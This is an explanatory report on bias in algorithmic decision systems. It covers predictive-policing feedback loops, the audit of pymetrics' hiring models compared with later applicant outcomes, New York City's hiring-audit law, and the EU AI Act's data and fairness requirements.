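A University of Washington experiment found that people tended to mirror biased advice when shortlisting candidates, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four had equal qualifications, and details such as their names hinted at their race. Participants chose first without advice, then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The senior author, Aylin Caliskan, said that real hiring data are almost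 impossible to get, which is why so much of the evidence on oversight comes from experiments like this one.

### When decisions become training data

A feedback loop occurs when a model's predictions affect the data used to update it. Predictive policing is the standard example. The software sends officers where the police have recorded the most crime, the officers find crime there, and their reports go into the next prediction.

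#### Drawing balls from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. The urn might start with 50 red balls for area A and 50 black balls for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is the model's estimate of A's share of crime.

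If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck, and that level is not necessarily half. If the urn started with 20 red balls and 80 black ones, based on old records, A's long-run share would usually end up between about 13 and 28 percent. The police would never learn that the areas have the same crime rate by patrolling more.

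Now suppose the crime rates differ, so that a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B. If there are 50 balls of each colour at the start, the first day adds on average 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 red balls and 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 black ones. The officer is then slightly more likely to visit B the next day. From then on, B gains more balls because it gets more visits and because each visit is more likely to find a crime. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run all patrols go to B, although a split proportionate to the crime rates would send 47.6 percent of them to A.

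The long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear. On the urn's average path, B wouldn't have twice as many balls as A until A had about a thousand times as many as it started with, which would take one officer about 4,000 years. Larger differences in crime rates speed this up, as does software that gives more weight to recent crimes, such as the policing program PredPol.

Crimes that residents report themselves also weaken the loop, because these reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be. If x is A's long-run share of patrols, Ensign and colleagues' formula is

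x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ ),

where λ is A's share of reported crime and κ is the total weight of reported crime divided by the weighted difference between the areas in discovered crime. The table applies it to two pairs of crime rates, assuming that residents' reports match the true rates.

| Crime rates in A and B | A's proportionate share of patrols | Discovered crime only | Reports have 10% of the weight | Reports have 50% of the weight |
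|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 0% | 37.6% | 46.4% |
| 10% and 30% | 25% | 0% | 4.7% | 17.7% |

The distortion almost disappears when the areas are similar and residents report plenty of crime, but B still gets more than its share when it actually has much more crime.

The underlying mistake is to count crimes without adjusting for the number of patrols. Ensign and colleagues therefore filter the data before the model receives it. If 80 percent of patrols go to B, the software could keep only 20 percent of the crimes officers discover there and 80 percent of those they discover in A. If crime rates were equal, both areas would then add the same number of records on average (0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8).

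#### The EU's simulation

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2022) ran similar simulations for its report on bias in algorithms. In each round, crimes happened, police or residents recorded some of them, an algorithm predicted where crime would occur, and patrols went there. In one test, two districts had the same crime rate but started with 20 and 80 percent of the patrols. A simple rule that allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept the 20/80 split indefinitely. After about 40 weeks, Naive Bayes, a basic machine learning method, sent every patrol to the district that had started with 80 percent.

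A learning algorithm can exaggerate small differences. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and an algorithm allocates patrols using only the crime recorded in the last round, doubling whatever lead it finds. If patrols start at 45 and 55 percent, police record crime in the same proportions. The next split is 40/60, then 30/70, then 10/90, and then the second district gets all the patrols.

In FRA's simulation, chance was enough to start the process. Both districts had equal crime and started with equal patrols, but the naive Bayes model still ended up sending all patrols to one district. Each district ended up with all the patrols in five of the ten runs. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

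In a second simulation, covering 25 neighbourhoods, FRA predicted crime with a method modelled on earthquake aftershocks and concentrated patrols on the five neighbourhoods with the highest predicted crime. Even when the historical data matched the true crime rates exactly, after a simulated year the algorithm overestimated crime in those five and underestimated it elsewhere. An auditor would have passed the original dataset, because the bias developed afterwards.

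These are computer models, not observations of a police force. FRA assumed that a patrol makes police five times as likely to detect a crime, and left out the officers who would normally question a prediction. It found that correcting historical records alone did little. Limiting extreme predictions helped somewhat, and so did higher reporting rates, as long as those rates were similar everywhere. If residents of one district reported far more of the crime they experienced than residents elsewhere, that district could get most of the patrols despite having slightly less crime.

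FRA makes the same point about hiring, credit and fraud detection, where a model learns only about the people it selected. FRA recommends continuing to collect some data that the model's predictions have not influenced, such as the randomly chosen applications that the Dutch benefits agency added to its training data.

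## Hiring tools: bias audits compared with later decisions

Researchers can rarely compare a bias audit with the audited system's later decisions, but they have done so for pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers. In 2020 its software passed an audit by university researchers. Another team later obtained about 4.2 million of the software's recommendations. In about a tenth of the jobs they could test, the software recommended Black applicants at a rate below the usual US threshold.

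### How pymetrics built its models

pymetrics, founded in 2013, scored applicants on how they played twelve online games. It adapted the games from psychology experiments to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism, so nobody could win or lose them. For each job, it trained a model to find applicants who played like the employer's best staff.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe three sets of players behind each model:

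- The "in group" was usually 50 to 100 current employees whom the employer rated as high performers.
- The "out group" was a sample of other players from pymetrics's database, meant to resemble likely applicants.
- The "bias group" was usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and ethnicity, with equal shares from each official US category.

The algorithm learned to tell the in group from the out group using 64 measurements of how people played. The label was therefore "resembles our current high performers", which can carry over any bias in the employer's hiring and performance ratings.

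pymetrics relied on the bias group to catch such problems. It ran each model on this group and calculated the impact ratio at two cut-offs, the top half of scores and the top 30 percent. If the ratio fell below 0.8, the limit in the US four-fifths rule, pymetrics looked for another combination of measurements that would pass. If it found none, it asked the employer to choose different employees, or abandoned the model. This made the four-fifths rule a design target, which Raghavan and Kim warn against.

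### What the 2020 audit checked

pymetrics paid for the audit, which computer scientists at Northeastern University carried out in summer 2020. They called it a cooperative audit, because the company gave outsiders access to its source code, internal documents and data. Outsiders without such access can only test a system from the outside, while employees have the access but not the independence.

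The researchers had a conflict of interest because pymetrics paid for the audit. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them. They took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering their findings. They also published the contract and budget, kept their tests secret from the company, and retained the right to publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem.

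The researchers examined code from seven finished projects, one of which came with its data, and asked five questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five ethnic categories |
| Do the models use sex or ethnicity as inputs? | No, nor obvious proxies such as postcodes |
| Can an employer get a biased model approved by supplying manipulated employee data? | Not in the researchers' attempts; the software either corrected the bias or blocked the model |
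| Could a pymetrics data scientist release an untested model? | The software allowed it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer made it unlikely |
| Does filling in missing game results distort the bias test? | Some groups had more missing results, but other ways of filling them in barely changed the ratios |

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the considerable limits they listed. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance. They also left out the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on models in use, so the audit tested models on the bias group rather than on actual applicants.

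Wilson and colleagues doubted whether the bias group resembled those people, because it included only players who had applied to pymetrics's earlier clients and had answered an optional survey. The company said that over 75 percent of players answered, and that its own study had found similar response patterns across groups. The researchers found this somewhat reassuring. They also considered the yearly checks a reasonable safeguard, but had not audited those checks.

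Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the academic paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, omits its section on model training at the company's request and refers readers to the paper for a version without trade secrets. A cooperative audit gives outsiders unusual access, but the company still influences what they test and what the public can read.

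### What happened to real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that pymetrics scored between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto the study. The pymetrics software recommended 58 percent of applicants for the average position. The rest had little chance of reaching a human recruiter, since a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average.

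Taken together, the recommendations look fair by the four-fifths rule. The software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. A similar analysis published earlier by researchers at pymetrics also found no ratio below the 0.80 threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if it failed the rule and the gap was statistically significant. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

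| Group | Recommended overall | Positions tested | With adverse impact, before correction | With adverse impact, after correction | Share of the group's applications going to these positions (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

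Correcting for the hundreds of positions tested reduced the number found to have adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how widespread the problem was, but a regulator investigating one employer might reasonably look at the uncorrected result for that employer's jobs.

The flagged positions made up a tenth of the positions but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. They averaged about 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with at most about 170 for the other tested positions. This difference may be partly because the test missed similar gaps in positions with fewer applicants.

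If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Adverse impact against Black applicants varied by occupation. After correction, it appeared in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions and 2 of 64 sales positions.

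The 2020 audit left out groups defined by both race and sex, which fared worse on one measure, the share of a group's applications that went to positions with adverse impact against that group. For Black women, the share was 44 percent. This is partly because comparing more groups makes a ratio below 0.8 more likely. Testing by sex alone flagged only 17 positions for adverse impact against women and one for adverse impact against men.

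#### Rejection by every employer

Employers that use the same vendor may also reject the same people. Of the applicants who applied to four positions screened by pymetrics, 10 percent were recommended for none of them. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42 percent, about 3 percent would have been rejected all four times. pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar models repeatedly scored the same results.

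Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 pymetrics applicants through 495 of the company's models, and at least 52 models recommended each person. Applicants choosing among a realistic range of jobs would still have to apply for about 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

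#### Limits of the study

About 60 percent of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. They probably do understate the number of people affected, but the measured ratio for a single position could be too high or too low if the people who answered differed from those who didn't.

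The researchers also had no measure of how good the applicants were and did not know whom the employers eventually hired. Their results can justify an investigation under US law but do not prove that any employer acted illegally. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), their summary for a general audience, says the tools "increase racial bias". The study can't establish an increase because it did not compare the software with human recruiters screening the same applicants.

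### Why the results might differ

The two studies are compatible. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that pymetrics ran its bias test as described, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to people who applied for each job. Nobody has established why so many positions fell below the threshold, though several explanations are plausible.

The applicants may have differed from the bias group. Suppose a model recommends 60 percent of people under 35 and 40 percent of older people, whatever their race. If half of each racial group in the bias group is under 35, the model recommends 50 percent of each and the ratio is 1. If 80 percent of the white applicants for a job are under 35, but only 20 percent of the Black applicants are, the model recommends 56 percent of the white applicants and 44 percent of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.79.

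Many models may also have passed by a small margin. The average ratio across positions was 0.84 for Black applicants, so a slight change in who applied, or chance alone, could push a position's ratio below 0.8. The significance test checks whether the two groups' rates differ, not whether the ratio is reliably below 0.8. A model with a true ratio of 0.82 could therefore count as showing adverse impact if its measured ratio happened to be 0.78.

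Some models may not have followed the standard process. One of the seven projects Wilson and colleagues examined used code heavily modified for a client, and they said their conclusions did not cover such cases. Their audit also described the process during one summer, while the later data cover four years.

Finally, the yearly checks may have missed problems. pymetrics told the auditors that it compared each model's results for real applicants and replaced any model that failed, but neither study established how often this happened. Even a reliable yearly check would come too late to help someone the model had rejected months earlier.

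Bommasani and colleagues' paper does not include a response from pymetrics, which another company bought in August 2022.

### New York City's audit law

Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may screen job candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

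The law concerns a tool's results and does not require an audit of its training data. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at least calculate impact ratios by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median. Employers must publish these figures, the source of the data and the number of people whose group is unknown. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data but must not infer anyone's ethnicity.

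Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although the employer may still violate federal, state or city laws against discrimination.

#### Using other employers' data

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. An employer new to the tool may therefore publish an audit that includes none of its own decisions.

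Even an employer that contributes data to a combined audit may hardly affect the result. Suppose a vendor has data on 20,000 Black applicants and 20,000 white applicants, and its tool selected half of each group. An employer then adds data on 100 Black applicants, all of whom the tool rejected, and 100 white applicants, half of whom it selected. The combined impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.995, and the employer can publish that figure although its own ratio is zero.

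In the pymetrics data, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, but 82 positions showed adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's guidance for not distinguishing overall ratios from those for individual positions, and recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained some identical results, probably from the same analyses.

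About 16 percent of the reports used test data. The city allows this when there are too few real records, but it sets no standards for the data. One audit used a random number generator to create applicants' scores. Random scores will give similar results for every group, whatever the real tool does.

#### Missing data and low ratios

In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' sex or ethnicity was unknown. Sometimes these applicants far outnumbered those whose group was known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 90 of 200 from group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their group. If all 100 belonged to group B and the employer rejected them, B's selection rate would fall to 90 out of 300 and the ratio to 0.6. If the employer selected them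 all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

With this method, 70 percent of the published ratios could have true values below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share below 0.8 would be 28 percent.

Even without adjustment, 53 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Some of these low ratios may reflect chance in small groups, because each audit contains many ratios. Still, some employers do publish unfavourable results.

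#### When employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

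For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. They might not use an automated hiring tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. They might also have sent notices by email or posted an audit where the students didn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is complying. Counting the employers that published an audit doesn't show how many should have.

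This also makes the published results hard to interpret. In Wright and colleagues' sample, nearly all the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers thought lawyers might advise an employer that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing evidence of discrimination. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant bring a lawsuit like *Mobley v. Workday*. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 would be about $547,500 a year if each day counted as one violation, and the city would first have to discover that the employer was using a covered tool.

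Enforcement has relied mainly on complaints, although applicants rarely know enough to make one. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same 32. The technology blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had received only two complaints in two years and that its information line correctly routed only 3 of 12 test calls about the law. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools.

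Better checks of published audits would not affect employers that publish none. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the authorities before they use a tool, and that the authorities publish all audits in one place. This would make audits easier to find and compare, but employers could still decide that the law did not cover their tools. Requiring vendors to name their clients could help identify those employers, but Wright and colleagues note that a city has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

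Auditors also need data that vendors often control. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Some auditors told them they had serious difficulty getting the data they needed. Bommasani and colleagues could compare individual positions only because pymetrics volunteered its records, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access, similar to the one the EU's Digital Services Act provides for very large online platforms.

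## What the EU AI Act requires of training data, and who checks

The EU's AI Act regulates both the results of a hiring tool and the data behind it, while New York City's law covers only the results. Article 10 of the Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, so a company that sells a hiring tool must examine the tool's training, validation and test data. An employer that only uses the tool does not have to, but an employer that trains a ranking tool on its own 10,000 old applications counts as a provider.

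The EU amended Article 10 in July 2026, mainly to move the permission to use sensitive data into the new Article 4a. The duties on data quality did not change. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current wording.

### Article 10, clause by clause

Paragraph 2 requires data governance practices that are "appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system and lists eight matters they must cover. Clauses (a) to (e) concern how the provider put the dataset together.

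| Clause | What the provider must deal with | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Relevant design choices, such as predicting "good hire" | Which choices are relevant |
| (b) | How it collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose | What to do about old records that nobody documented |
| (c) | Labelling, cleaning, updating and merging | How accurate labels must be, and whether anyone has to recheck them |
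| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | What evidence the assumptions need |
| (e) | Whether enough suitable data are available | How much is enough, overall or for each group |

Clause (d) may prove the most useful of these. It would have required the developer of the US health software that disadvantaged Black patients to address the assumption that costs measure medical need.

Clause (f) requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases" that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take particular care where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a fraud model selects the files that become its next training examples. But the AI Act doesn't define bias, list the groups to compare or prescribe a test, so the employer could compare groups A and B without checking for bias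 against women over 50.

Clause (g) requires "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, but sets no limit on how much bias may remain. Reweighing the employer's table might count as mitigation even if the model still learned the recruiters' distrust of foreign experience.

Under clause (h), the provider must identify gaps in the data that prevent it from complying and work out how to address them. The employer's most obvious gap is that it has no outcomes for the applicants it turned away. However, the employer itself judges whether this gap prevents compliance, and could decide that it doesn't.

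Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends to use the system. This supports comparing the employer's table with the people who will apply, which gives group B a representation ratio of 0.67. It is unclear whether that ratio is sufficient. A provider may combine datasets to meet the standard, so the employer could make up the shortfall from another source.

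Almost no real dataset is perfect, so the law needed some qualification like "to the best extent possible". It is unclear whether a provider must do everything technically possible or only what it can reasonably afford. For example, an employer with incomplete employment histories could try to contact everyone whose history is missing, or argue that this would cost too much. The European Commission's summary, which isn't legally binding, drops both "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" and describes the data as "representative, and free of errors".

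Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the setting where the system will operate, including its geography and how people there behave. A developer that trained a skin-disease model on patients in two US states would need to consider how patients in Spain differ before selling the model there.

### When the rules apply

Providers don't have to comply with Article 10 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also created Article 4a, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit, education and public benefits. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028.

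A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore reach new private employers for years without an Article 10 check. It is unclear whether retraining a tool on new data would count as a significant change. If it does, some providers will have a reason to keep using their old data.

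### Harmonised standards

Much of the vagueness in Article 10 is deliberate. EU product laws usually set the aims and leave the technical details to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Following the resulting standards is voluntary, but once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that conform to it get a "presumption of conformity" with the law, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. Authorities then start by assuming that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

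According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), the first AI Act standard to get this status was EN 18286, on quality management, which the European Commission cited on 14 October. Two drafts that directly concern Article 10 are still in progress.

#### prEN 18284, on datasets

The draft standard on dataset quality, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. Article 10(3) uses nearly the same words, so the standard could define "sufficiently representative" more precisely.

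In June 2025, the draft had separate chapters on raw data and labels, and others on releasing, maintaining and retiring a dataset, according to *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025). Davenport, who convenes the group drafting both standards, said the group was not standardising the permission to use sensitive data, partly because its members lacked the expertise to turn words like "strictly necessary" into a technical rule.

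#### prEN 18283, on bias

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. It covers bias from the data and from other sources, such as the design of the algorithm. As Napolitano describes it, a provider must first identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter. For each risk, the provider then chooses a fairness measure, justifies the choice and sets a tolerance, meaning the largest error it will accept. It must fix these tolerances before testing. The results go into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

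For the employer's ranking tool, one entry might concern the risk of rejecting suitable applicants from group B. The employer could choose equal opportunity as the measure, reasoning that a lost job does more harm than a wasted interview, and accept a difference of up to 5 percentage points.

The draft requires the provider to show that its system is acceptable, which matters a great deal for small groups. With 200 test applicants from group A and 40 from group B, a gap of 12.5 percentage points may not be statistically significant, although the confidence interval extends to a 29-point disadvantage for group B. If the provider has set a tolerance of 10 points, it can't show that the gap is within that limit, and the tool fails. If the whole interval had to lie within 10 points, even a tool that gave everyone a 50 percent chance of a favourable outcome would need about 525 test applicants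 from each group to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's outputs, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. A practical reason is that providers don't control what recruiters do with their rankings. But in the pymetrics case, real applicants' results revealed adverse impact after the company's own tests had shown none, and a provider could comply with the draft without ever comparing such results.

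### Should providers choose the measure?

Fairness measures conflict when groups have different base rates, so any single compulsory measure would suit some uses badly. Missing a cancer and wrongly rejecting a job application are different kinds of error, and the provider often knows most about how its system makes them. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, see clear benefits in leaving technical detail to standards bodies, which can adapt faster than legislators. They also warn that a bias standard could be too vague to help anyone, or too prescriptive for the variety of systems it covers. Letting providers choose and justify a measure avoids being too prescriptive.

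The main objection is that the choice of fairness measure can decide whether a tool passes. In an example from Napolitano, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 from the first group and 20 from the second are qualified. A tool that finds 80 percent of the qualified people in each group recommends 40 from the first and 16 from the second. It satisfies equal opportunity, but its impact ratio is 0.4, so it would fail a test of demographic parity.

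Fixing the tolerances before the official test is a good rule, but a provider could run informal tests first and then pick a measure it knows the tool will pass. A provider may also sincerely disagree with a regulator about what is fair. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed adverts for preschool teacher jobs in France to women 93 percent of the time, and adverts for mechanic jobs to women 6 percent of the time. In 2025 both the Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, told the French regulator that it was simply trying to reach the people most interested.

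According to its official summary in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft covers, among other things, "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". That is an odd starting point for protecting applicants, though the requirement to begin with the Charter's list partly makes up for this.

Davis and Schmidt are also concerned about legitimacy, because deciding how much inequality is acceptable is a political question and the members of a standards committee are mostly technical experts whom nobody elected. In January 2025 the European Commission told CEN and CENELEC to bring in people who know about fundamental rights and data protection. Davis and Schmidt concede that criticising this arrangement is easier than suggesting a better one.

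It seems reasonable to let providers choose a measure if they justify it, but letting them set the tolerance is harder to defend, since a lax limit can make any measure meaningless. A related draft on risk management has the same weakness. It requires objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that promote equal treatment, lists "ambiguity in thresholds" among the open challenges. Applicants have no right to see the bias profile, which only the provider and the authorities can read. If providers had to publish it, outsiders could at least dispute a lax tolerance.

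### Who checks

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring, credit, education and public benefits, the provider does this itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require assessment by an outside body. Regulated products follow the procedures in their own product laws, some of which involve an outside body.

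A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk. The Act exempts a system in a listed use if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it should exclude most tools that rank applicants. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to enter.

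The interviews in FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggest that providers will make mistakes in deciding whether their systems are high-risk. One person thought their system wasn't high-risk because it processed no personal data. Another thought that existing safeguards had removed every risk. Neither reason comes from the Act. People working with the same system sometimes classified it differently. FRA also warns that developers might avoid the rules by presenting simpler methods, such as logistic regression, as ordinary software.

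#### Authorities

National market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market. Data protection authorities do this for law enforcement, migration and justice. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both, as well as AI in very large online platforms, with some exceptions. The Office can impose fines and order a company to withdraw a system. When national authorities ask it to act, it has four months to announce whether it will.

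Article 77 gives further powers to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies. They can obtain documentation that the Act requires if they need it for their work, and can sometimes have the market surveillance authority organise a technical test of the system. Since the 2026 amendments, they must send their requests to that authority, which must respond "without undue delay". They can still ask companies directly if another law allows it.

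This is probably the best chance for specialists in discrimination to see how a provider examined its data. But they need to know which systems to ask about and have staff who can interpret the answers. FRA reports that some data protection authorities struggle to find the resources for their existing duties.

#### Monitoring after the sale

Providers must also monitor their high-risk systems once they are in use. The European Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses begin to apply. It was originally going to prescribe a template.

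Monitoring could supply the evidence on real outcomes that prEN 18283 only recommends collecting. A provider might compare each employer's actual selection rates with those from its own tests, as pymetrics said it did every year. The employer would have to share its decisions, and the provider would need to know which groups the applicants belong to.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

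Article 27 separately requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of areas where private organisations may provide such services. A city that uses a high-risk tool to choose cashiers has to do an assessment, but a supermarket that uses the same tool doesn't.

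According to FRA, the deployer must complete the assessment before using the system, and must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

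The deployer must update the assessment when any of this changes and send the results to the market surveillance authority. It must also enter a summary in the EU database, which the public can search except for systems used in areas such as policing and migration. The deployer may reuse earlier work, including an assessment by the provider. FRA's description predates the 2026 amendments, which brought "greater allowances" for these assessments, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

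A data audit examines the records behind a model, whereas an impact assessment examines what could happen to people when an organisation uses the model. At Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, a data audit could have exposed the nationality indicator and the unreliable labels. An impact assessment should have found problems outside the dataset, for example that officials could reclaim years of benefit over a missing document, or that they didn't know why the model had selected a file. But Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to test the model for bias, so a city could describe the risk of discrimination well without finding out whether any is occurring.

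Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, which advises researchers with EU funding, divides the assessment into two stages. The first covers planning, scoping and identifying risks, and the second covers analysing and managing them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies, so member states may require more of them, whereas the duties of providers are the same throughout the EU. On that view, a country could make its benefits agency do a much more thorough assessment, but it couldn't use the AI Act to impose stricter data requirements on the company that built the software.

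### How organisations assess these risks in practice

FRA's study gives some idea of how ready organisations are for these requirements. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The sample is small, and practice may have improved since the interviews, which took place before official guidance existed.

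None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Their assessments mostly covered data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk. They knew more about discrimination than the people FRA had interviewed for a similar report in 2020, but they didn't necessarily act on that knowledge. One organisation that used AI in recruitment had measured bias by sex and age but introduced no new measures afterwards. One provider said it hadn't developed internal guidelines because its customers hadn't shown enough interest in fundamental rights.

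FRA emphasises that no one interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and no one interviewed about benefits mentioned the right to social security. This may be partly because they were unfamiliar with the Charter's wording. One benefits provider did mention that people could lose income, and several people in education worried that software could misjudge how well a child reads. One school had noticed that its software might underrate children who spoke another language at home and got the provider to adjust the texts, while another told parents that the software's analyses were "completely objective".

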